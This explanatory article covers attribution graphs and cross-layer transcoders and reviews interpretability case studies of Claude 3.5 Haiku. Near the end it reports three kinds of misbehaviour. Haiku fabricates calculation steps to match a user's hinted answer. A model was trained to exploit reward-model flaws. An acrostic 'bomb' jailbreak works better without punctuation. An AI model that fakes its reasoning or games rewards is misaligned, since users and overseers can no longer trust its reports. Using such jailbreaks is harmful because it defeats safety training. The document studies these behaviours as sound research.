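Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but it has a separate direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for the third layer's MLP therefore adds up contributions from three layers of features:

ŷ₃ = W₁₃f₁ + W₂₃f₂ + W₃₃f₃

Here f₁ is the list of feature strengths at layer 1, and the matrix W₁₃ holds the directions that those features write into layer 3. Training reduces the squared prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty for each feature:

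λ tanh(c · ‖w‖ · f)

Here, f is the feature's strength, ‖w‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all the feature's directions, and λ and c are settings. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features and puts little pressure on those already strong.

Writing to many layers makes the graphs simpler. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep strengthening a piece of information or newer information outweighs it. Per-layer transcoders learn a new copy of the feature each time the model does this. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. The average path from the prompt to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer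 one.

| Largest cross-layer transcoder | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's transcoder has three times as many features as 18L's but misses almost twice as much. Haiku, the model the public used, may therefore score worse than Ameisen and colleagues report for 18L.

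### From a replacement model to an exact match

The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP outputs, and its attention works as in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the two models had the same most likely next token. They used only tokens that 18L predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial ones. With the 10-million-feature transcoder for 18L, the two models matched in 50% of cases.

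Errors build up because each layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers before it, and the transcoder never saw such input in training. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar problem in an image model. The model's performance stayed close to normal with substitutes in a few late layers, but fell when they were used throughout.

Because the copy picks a different token from the original model half the time, it can't explain a particular answer. The team therefore builds a local replacement model for each prompt. This model adds back the transcoder's error at every layer and token, as a fixed list of numbers called an error node. It also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from every other position, and the numbers by which the model divides its activations to keep them on a common scale.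 Both keep the values they had when the original model read the prompt.

The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The error nodes would ensure this match even if the transcoder were useless, so the match is no evidence that the transcoder is good. A better test is how much of the output depends on features and how much on error nodes.

### Edge weights, with an example

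A graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each position, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. The weight of the edge from a source feature to a target is

edge = source's strength × weight of the linear path to the target

The software computes the path weight by carrying the directions that the source writes along the residual stream and through the frozen attention to the target's position, then measuring how strongly the target's encoder responds. If the target is an output token, the last step instead uses the weights that produce the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Since the nonlinear parts are either frozen or inside the transcoder, a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input, apart from constants. The feature is active if this total input exceeds its threshold.

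As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attention head at "table" in "The keys on the table" puts 60% of its attention on "keys". If it put all of its attention there, the path from the plural-noun feature to the plural-verb feature would have a weight of 1.5, so the actual weight is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. The plural-noun feature has a strength of 2, so the edge is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

| Source | Strength | Path weight to plural-verb feature | Edge | Path weight to "are" | Edge |
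|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun, at "keys" | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Singular noun, at "table" | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| Plural verb, at "table" | 1.5 | – | – | 2 | 3.0 |
| Total | | | 1.5 | | 3.6 |

The plural-verb feature receives 1.5, which we assume is above its threshold, and passes 3.0 on to "are". The logit comes to 3.6.

The graph also predicts the effect of removing the plural-noun feature. The verb feature's input would fall to −0.3, which would switch that feature off, and the logit would drop from 3.6 to 0. Only 0.6 of that drop comes from the direct edge between the plural noun and "are". The rest comes through the verb feature, a path that a list of active features would not show.

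### Pruning, and two scores for what is missing

Real graphs can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the algorithm next removes the unimportant ones. It ignores the signs of the edge weights and converts each node's incoming edges into shares of their total. "Are" gets 75% from the plural-verb feature, 15% from the plural noun, and 5% each from the singular noun and the error node. The plural-verb feature gets 72% from the plural noun, 20% from the singular noun and 8% from the error node. To calculate a node's influence, the algorithm multiplies the shares along each path from the node to the output, then adds the results. The plural noun has an influence of 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.69, the singular noun 0.20 and the error node 0.11.

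By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. In our example, the plural-verb and plural-noun features together account for 82%. The singular-noun feature would be removed first, although it is the only one that lowers the logit of "are", so the pruned graph would not show any influence against that word.

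Two scores measure how much the error nodes contribute. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error node. If both noun features get all their input from the prompt, the score in our example is 0.69 + 0.20 = 0.89. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight given to influential nodes. In the example, it is about 0.96.

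For a cross-layer transcoder graph of how 18L completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was similar at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. Paths through per-layer transcoders are longer, so error nodes can enter at more points. Ameisen and colleagues found that, across their test prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders helped more than adding features, which had diminishing returns.

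Everything pruned from a graph counts as error when the graph is scored. The table shows the effect on one graph, for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams published in papers are even smaller. The team deliberately doesn't score them, because they often omit dull but necessary features, such as one for "this is a math problem". As a result, nobody knows what share of an answer these diagrams account for.

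### Grouping features by hand

In another acronym prompt, 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. For this prompt, it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three features raise the activation of the same later features. The researchers therefore treat them as one unit, called a supernode.

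Grouping is necessary because transcoder features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also found that features became more specific as the transcoder grew.

The groups depend on feature labels, which can be wrong. Arithmetic allows an unusually strict check, because one can run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues found several mistakes this way in labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it is active only when the two numbers being added end in 6 and 9. Features for refusal or harm can't be checked this way, and the researchers expect worse errors there.

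They also tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groups they needed. Later work has made some progress. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a system that cuts a graph from 600–5,000 features to 200–700, then groups features by concept. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) reports that its algorithm found groups similar to the manual ones for a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. That comparison covers only one well-known graph and includes no score.

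### Testing a graph by intervention

A graph describes the local replacement model, so it provides hypotheses about the original model. To test one, the researchers change a group of features in the original model, usually by reversing the sign of their strengths. They hold the MLP outputs at the altered values up to a chosen layer, freeze the attention patterns, and let the later layers run.

In the "DAG" example, suppressing the features for "Digital" weakened the features for saying "D" and "DA". In another test, 18L completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph showed one path from the word "sport" and another from Jordan's name. Suppressing either group of features made "basketball" much less likely but affected the other group less, as expected of parallel paths. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On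 the Biology of a Large Language Model*, added a safeguard by fixing their labels and groups before looking at the intervention results.

Some of this agreement is automatic. The edge from feature A to feature B measures how much A's directions change B's input along a frozen linear path. An intervention that changes A, with attention frozen and the layers in between held fixed, measures the same thing. Suppose A raises B, B raises C, and C raises an output token. A fall in B after suppressing A is almost no evidence that the graph is faithful. Changes in C and the output token are the real test, and Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect on the model's output as the most important evidence.

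The researchers also have some freedom in how they run these tests. They usually try several cut-off layers and report the one with the largest effect. If reversing the sign does little, they use a larger negative factor. For example, suppressing the group for saying "A" in the acronym made little difference at a factor of −1 but had an effect at −5. Ameisen and colleagues, who call their validation very coarse, suspect that stronger interventions are needed because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

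Two broader tests don't depend on chosen examples. In the first, the team set each feature in 20 graphs to zero, one at a time, and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly.

In the second test, the team applied the same disturbance to 18L and to its local replacement model, and compared how their activations changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They diverged further in later layers, much more in size than in direction, and larger transcoders did slightly worse. Claims about features a few layers apart are therefore more reliable than claims about a long chain. These results somewhat overstate the method's faithfulness, because the team also froze attention in the original model.

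### Why attention goes where it does

The example with "The keys on the table" assumed that a head at "table" draws 60% of its information from "keys". But to get the verb right, a model has to pick out the subject instead of the nearer noun, and the graph doesn't show how it does that.

Ameisen and colleagues describe cases in which this gap makes a graph useless. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model copied the name. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because of the letter B next to 1945, but not how the model identified the right option.

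In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to fill this gap. An attention head gives every earlier position a score and takes most from the positions that score highest. Before normalization, the score is

score = q · Mk

where q is the activation at the position that receives information, k is the activation at the position that might supply it, and M is a matrix of the head's weights. If q and k are each a sum of features, one can multiply out the product. With two features on each side, for instance, the score splits into four terms, one for each pair. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to that position. The method also calculates how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

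The second calculation is impractical with transcoders because the number of chains of heads that can carry information between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. This meant giving up the exact linear edges through the MLPs, and their attributions may hold only very close to the prompt in question.

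On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the team found heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped copying the name and suggested typical aunt names instead. On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended more to positions with a "correct answer" feature, most strongly when the context called for choosing an option. The team confirmed this by suppressing the feature at option B and adding it to the other options. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" feature arises from features for 1945 as the year the war ended and features for the end of World War II that are active on the question's words. The team could not trace the mechanism further because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

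When the researchers asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", one set of attention heads attended to "banana" if the stated color fitted, and another set did so if it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the stated color, but they found no clear evidence of that.

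The method explains the score of one position at a time, but how much a head attends to a position also depends on the scores of the others. To learn why a head gave the other positions little attention, a researcher still has to inspect their scores by hand. Kamath and colleagues also left out the effect of word order, which must matter if a text mentions several aunts. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, uses the same technique to explain a single head that helps with rhyme. At "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream", partly because of features for the vowel sound at the end of a line.

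### Inactive features, error nodes and single prompts

Attribution graphs contain only active features, but a feature can matter because something switched it off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model made up an answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph omits them. To capture such features, Ameisen and colleagues compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin, and kept every feature that was active in either. This works only if the researcher already suspects what to vary. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest a more automatic search for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed, but have not reported trying it.

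Error nodes are a larger obstacle on unusual text. When the team asked Haiku for password-stealing code, using scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. An auditor would care most about such prompts, which differ from the transcoder's training text. This problem helps explain why Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. No later method has removed it, as the multiple-choice example shows.

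A graph also covers just one prompt. In principle, the transcoder's weights give connections between features that hold for every prompt, but most of these connections are hard to interpret. Because millions of features share the same residual stream, nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Even among the largest positive weights in a sample from 18L, many linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Counting only pairs that do occur together makes the connections easier to interpret, but it leaves out cases in which one feature keeps another switched off.

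### Open tools for Gemma, Llama and Qwen

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes an open-source library that builds, prunes and displays these graphs and runs the interventions. The library works with Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source work. People without their own hardware can use it through Neuronpedia. The library gives outsiders access to the method, but it is not an independent check on it, because three of the four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a separate implementation at about the same time.

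The transcoders used to build a graph limit its quality, and few cross-layer transcoders are public. Sets exist for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For most larger models, users have to rely on per-layer transcoders, which, according to Hanna and colleagues, are easier to train but give less sparse circuits. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training more cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders with Gemma 3 4B and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

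Longer prompts activate more features, which limits what people can trace. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to judge whether generated code is correct. Its software keeps at most 8,192 features per graph and skips any prompt longer than 550 characters, about the length of a short paragraph.

### Mechanisms that the transcoder invents

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately and still compute it in a different way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using the fact that |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random lists finds this solution. But when one list, three ones followed by zeros, makes up 5% of the training data, the transcoder adds a feature that recognizes this list and writes out the whole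 answer.

The shortcut gives the right answer with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty, but the original layer has no such feature. If the first number rises slightly, only the first output should rise, whereas the invented feature raises the first three together. Olah therefore tried adding a loss term that penalizes differences between the two networks' responses to small input changes. In the toy example, the invented feature disappeared, although some others remained slightly off. He calls the note very preliminary. He also doubts that the responses should match perfectly in a large model, because superposition blurs them.

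Cross-layer transcoders can also hide interactions that take place over several layers. In Ameisen and colleagues' Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this exchange. They write that if 18L really works that way, the simpler cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) tests the problem on a network whose mechanism is known. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that the first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer combines the results. They then trained a per-layer transcoder and a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder used the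 second layer as the network does, but the cross-layer transcoder never activated any features there. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer.

They trace this to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's output directions. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of nine layers has a length of √9 = 3, while nine separate features, each writing with strength 1 to one layer, have lengths that add up to 9. Training therefore favors early features that write to many layers over intermediate steps.

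Evidence from real language models supports the same conclusion, but less directly. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the top output token came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution grew steadily with depth.

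The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma recites the MIT software license, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no such features and suggested pure memorization. The researchers concede that Gemma may rely on memorization here, which would make the per-layer graph the misleading one. But the verb features also work on text that Gemma can't have memorized, including a license the team made up, so the cross-layer graph seems to leave something out.

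In the comments below the post, one reader argued that a different mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for a test of such predictions. One author agreed that the test would be interesting but disagreed that it would settle the matter, since two different mechanisms can give the same output for every input. For example, repeated addition and the school method of multiplication give the same products. The author's stricter standard is the right one for someone who reads a graph to learn whether a model reasoned or recited.

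The researchers' preferred fix, which they had not tried, is to penalize each layer's direction separately, so that the penalty would no longer favor features that write to many layers. Another commenter tried this while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. A second proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training.

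Per-layer transcoders may not solve the problem either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which covers Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, argues in its subtitle that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons on 18L, though they expected even graphs made of neurons to yield useful insights. An advantage of such graphs is that neurons are part of the original model.

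## What attribution graphs found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces particular words in short texts. Their case studies include trivia, poetry, arithmetic, medicine and refusals. For most of them, the team built a graph for one output word and tested it by intervening in Haiku itself.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

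Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, by placing Dallas in Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas, or in one step, if training linked "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin".

In the graph, features for Dallas activate a group of features for Texas, although the prompt never mentions the state. Features for the word "capital" activate another group, labeled "say a capital", that makes Haiku more likely to name a capital. Both groups raise the probability of "Austin", partly through a third group labeled "say Austin". The graph also has direct positive edges from Dallas to "Austin", so this shortcut seems to operate alongside the two-step route.

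The team tested the graph by suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led Haiku to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most informative test, the team replaced the Texas features with those of another state. They built a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a group of California features in the position that the Texas features had occupied. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swaps with other places also worked, though some that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

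The swap shows that a representation of the state affects which capital Haiku names, and that the later steps can handle a different state. A direct link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce "Sacramento". It is less clear how much of the original answer came from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut, because the swap changes one route without measuring the other. The evidence comes from one sentence, with a second prompt to supply each replacement place.

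### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The team gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, says the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. They expected Haiku to write most of the line and only then look for a last word that both rhymed and made sense.

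The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". A graph for "like", an earlier word in the second line, contained the same rabbit features. These rabbit features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the phrase "like a starving".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line, ending in "habit". They also suppressed both the "rabbit" and "habit" features while activating a "green" feature taken from another poem, and tried this at each token of the prompt separately. It changed the probability of the last word only at the line break. Haiku's new lines led naturally to "green", although it doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

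These results support the claims that features at the line break can determine a word several tokens later and that they influence the words in between. Lindsey and colleagues tested the first claim more widely by injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended the line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

That figure doesn't measure how often Haiku plans its poems. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the rest, Haiku may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. The injections show that Haiku can write toward a word that researchers supply, but it might do so even in a poem where it had set no goal of its own. The detailed evidence that Haiku chooses its own target comes mainly from the carrot couplet.

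### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main paths. One adds approximate values, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other uses the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Haiku answers 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

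The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in text with no plus sign, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before Haiku predicts the year. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. This is good evidence that Haiku reuses the same step in different settings, although the team didn't explain how Haiku recognizes that a citation calls for addition.

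When the researchers asked for the answer in one word and then asked how Haiku got it, Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. A graph for the one-word answer had the same features as the original graph and no sign of that procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately. Nothing in the experiment indicates that the part of the model producing the explanation had access to the calculation, so the mismatch doesn't mean that Haiku was hiding its method.

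The detailed account covers one sum, asked in two ways, and a few examples from other settings. The digit labels are more reliable than most feature labels because the team checked them on all 10,000 sums.

### Opposites in three languages

In another study, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "small" when prompted in English, French and Chinese. The graphs for the three prompts share features for smallness, opposites and largeness. Other features track the prompt's language and determine whether the answer is "big" or its French or Chinese equivalent.

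The team changed each of these ingredients separately:

| What the team replaced | Replacement | Result in each language |
|---|---|---|
| Features for opposites | Features for synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" |
| Features for "small" | Features for "hot", from an English prompt | An opposite of "hot" |
| Features for the prompt's language | Features for a different language | The answer in that other language |

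Features from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese, so Haiku uses at least some of the same mechanisms in all three languages. But the synonym swap required setting the features to about six times their normal strength. The graphs also differed more than the simplified diagrams suggest. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

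For a broader measure, the team compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They counted the features active in both versions and divided by the number active in either. The overlap was highest in Haiku's middle layers and low near the input and output. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. This comparison covers far more text than the antonym prompts, but it doesn't show that the shared features have the same effect in each language.

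Anthropic describes the shared features as evidence of a kind of universal "language of thought", but Lindsey and colleagues note that English still has a special role. The shared features for largeness often promote the English words more directly than those of other languages, so English seems to be the default output.

### Known and unknown names

When asked which sport a made-up person named Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies with an apology that it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The difference presumably comes from the training that turned the model into an assistant.

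In the chat version, features for the conversation format activate a group labeled "can't answer", whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan's sport, features for known people and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" group and the unfamiliar-name features, and Haiku outputs "Basketball". On this account, Haiku declines by default and doesn't first need to detect that it doesn't know the answer.

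Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. Many of the interventions also needed strengths well above normal.

The team used the same features to examine a mistake that Haiku makes without intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active. When the team suppressed them strongly, Haiku eventually declined to answer. It declined without any suppression when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

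Recognizing Karpathy's name therefore seems to have switched off the refusal even though Haiku couldn't correctly name one of his papers. This explanation of the error is plausible, but it is based on only two questions about sport and two about papers. Many invented facts don't involve famous names, and we can't tell from these prompts whether the same circuit causes them.

### Working backwards from a hint

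The reasoning Haiku writes out before answering may not match how it reached the answer. In one maths problem, Haiku wrote that it used the square root of 64 to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows that it did. In another, it claimed to find the cosine of 23,423 with a calculator, which it doesn't have, and the graph shows no calculation. The researchers think it was guessing, though they can't rule out a calculation that their tools missed.

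In the third problem, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out an answer of 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, that number comes from the user's 4 and the 5 that Haiku was about to multiply by. Haiku had divided 4 by 5 to get the cosine that would lead to the user's answer, then presented it as a step in the calculation.

The output alone would not have revealed this, because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. But suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. With the square root, it still reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, although it sometimes second-guessed itself.

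Changing the hint is the simplest way to show that the user's answer determines the written steps, and it doesn't require a graph. The graph also shows the division by 5. It doesn't show why Haiku relied on the hint, because that depends on attention, which the method doesn't explain. Lindsey and colleagues also note that they had a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor reading an ordinary chain of reasoning would have no such guess.

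### Diagnoses, refusals and a hidden goal

In a medical example, a patient who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, pain below the right ribs and abnormal liver tests. Haiku suggests asking about visual disturbances. The graph contains features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt doesn't name it. Suppressing these features led Haiku to suggest asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder, the other diagnosis represented in the graph.

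The team gives three more medical examples, and the last is much less clear. A man has swollen ankles and is short of breath, and Haiku suggests asking about chest pain. His symptoms feed into features for heart failure, but only weakly into features for a heart attack and related conditions. The researchers couldn't tell whether Haiku was weighing the two diagnoses.

One jailbreak got past Haiku's refusal training by hiding the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words. Haiku produced the word letter by letter without first activating features for its meaning, so it began to answer and refused only in the next sentence. When researchers activated a feature for making a bomb as soon as Haiku had written the word, Haiku could refuse immediately. The graph also suggested that Haiku waits for a new sentence before switching to a refusal, which predicts that the jailbreak should work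 better without punctuation. Asking Haiku to leave out punctuation did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

The team also studied refusals across 200 harmful requests from a public collection and found several dozen features that consistently influenced them. Features for particular dangers tended to activate more general features for harmful requests. The specific features respond mainly to ordinary text and the general ones to chat conversations, which suggests that assistant training connected the model's existing representations of dangers to a common refusal response.

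The paper also examines a different model, which another team had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the separate models that score answers during training. One feature for those flaws was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format, but on only one of the same prompts without that format. Suppressing it and related features cut the probability of an unrequested closing verse, which the flawed reward model supposedly scored highly, from about 48% to 12%. Another such habit, recommending chocolate in recipes, depended mostly on other pathways. The researchers knew in advance which goal to look for, and the training text had described it explicitly.

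### What the successful cases leave out

Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts, though they call the figure hard to quantify. They write that the examples in the paper are success cases, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

For the published cases, the researchers chose prompts that they thought might be interesting, kept those whose graphs they could understand, and simplified the graphs into diagrams. Because the prompts were chosen this way, the success rate on random user messages could be quite different from a quarter. It is probably lower, because real conversations are often longer and messier than these prompts.

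The second filter favors computations that pass through a few nameable concepts, such as Dallas, Texas and Austin. Even if Haiku answered most questions by combining hundreds of weak associations, the graphs for those answers would be hard to read and would mostly end up among the failures, so the collection would still consist largely of tidy chains of reasoning. The collection shows that such chains exist in Haiku, but it is weak evidence of how common they are.

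A Dallas graph for one of Google's open Gemma models indicates how much the third filter removes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports that the full graph has 1,182 features above the paper's threshold for influence, while the public, hand-curated version keeps 22, in five named groups. Many of the omitted features are probably dull but necessary.

Some kinds of prompt fail for reasons that the case studies themselves illustrate:

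| What the researcher wants to know | Example | Why the graph falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Why the model used one part of the prompt | The user's hint about the cosine | The method doesn't explain attention |
| Why something didn't happen | No refusal right after Haiku spelled out "bomb" | The graph contains only active features |
| How the model handled unusual text | A request in scrambled spelling | Error nodes replace most of the features |
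| How the model weighed many clues | The patient with swollen ankles | Many weak influences act in parallel |

Automation could reduce the first two filters by making it practical to examine prompts without first picking out the promising ones. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features in 1,000 graphs for continuations of Wikipedia text. A language model then flagged the interesting graphs for people to review. The starting sample is less selective than a set of hand-picked puzzles, but choosing only the flagged graphs would bring back some of the same bias.

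### Deciding where to break a line

The case studies mostly treat a concept as a feature that is either active or not, which works less well for a quantity such as length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains and judge whether the next word will fit. It receives the text as tokens, so it can't look at the page or count the characters one by one.

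Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku adds up token lengths and represents the running count as a position along a curve in activation space. The curve is a manifold, the mathematical term for a shape that looks like a line or a flat surface up close. A family of features covers the curve, each active over part of it. The researchers compare these features to place cells, brain cells that become active when an animal is in a particular location.

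Attention heads then "twist" the curves to estimate how far away the end of the line is. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose Haiku represents each length as a point on a circle, at 4 degrees per character. A line width of 50 is at 200 degrees, and a current count of 45 is at 180. A head that rotates the count forward by 20 degrees makes the two points coincide exactly when five characters remain. If the head compares the points by the cosine of the angle between them, the result is 1 at a count of 45 and 0.5 at a count of 30. Other heads with different rotations could detect other distances. Haiku's actual curves are more complicated than a circle.

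Given this result, several features that appear to represent separate concepts in a graph may be neighboring sections of one curve, and a larger dictionary might divide that curve into more pieces. The graph could then list many connections between features where a single rotation would describe the computation better. Lindsey and colleagues had already suggested that their addition features might also form a larger geometric structure.

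Attempts to repeat the line-break study on open models have given mixed results. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares several models on the same task and finds that size alone doesn't determine how well they place line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the analysis on open models including Llama 3.1 8B and reports a result contrary to Anthropic's. Other models may therefore not count characters the way Haiku does.

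### Capitals and articles in open models

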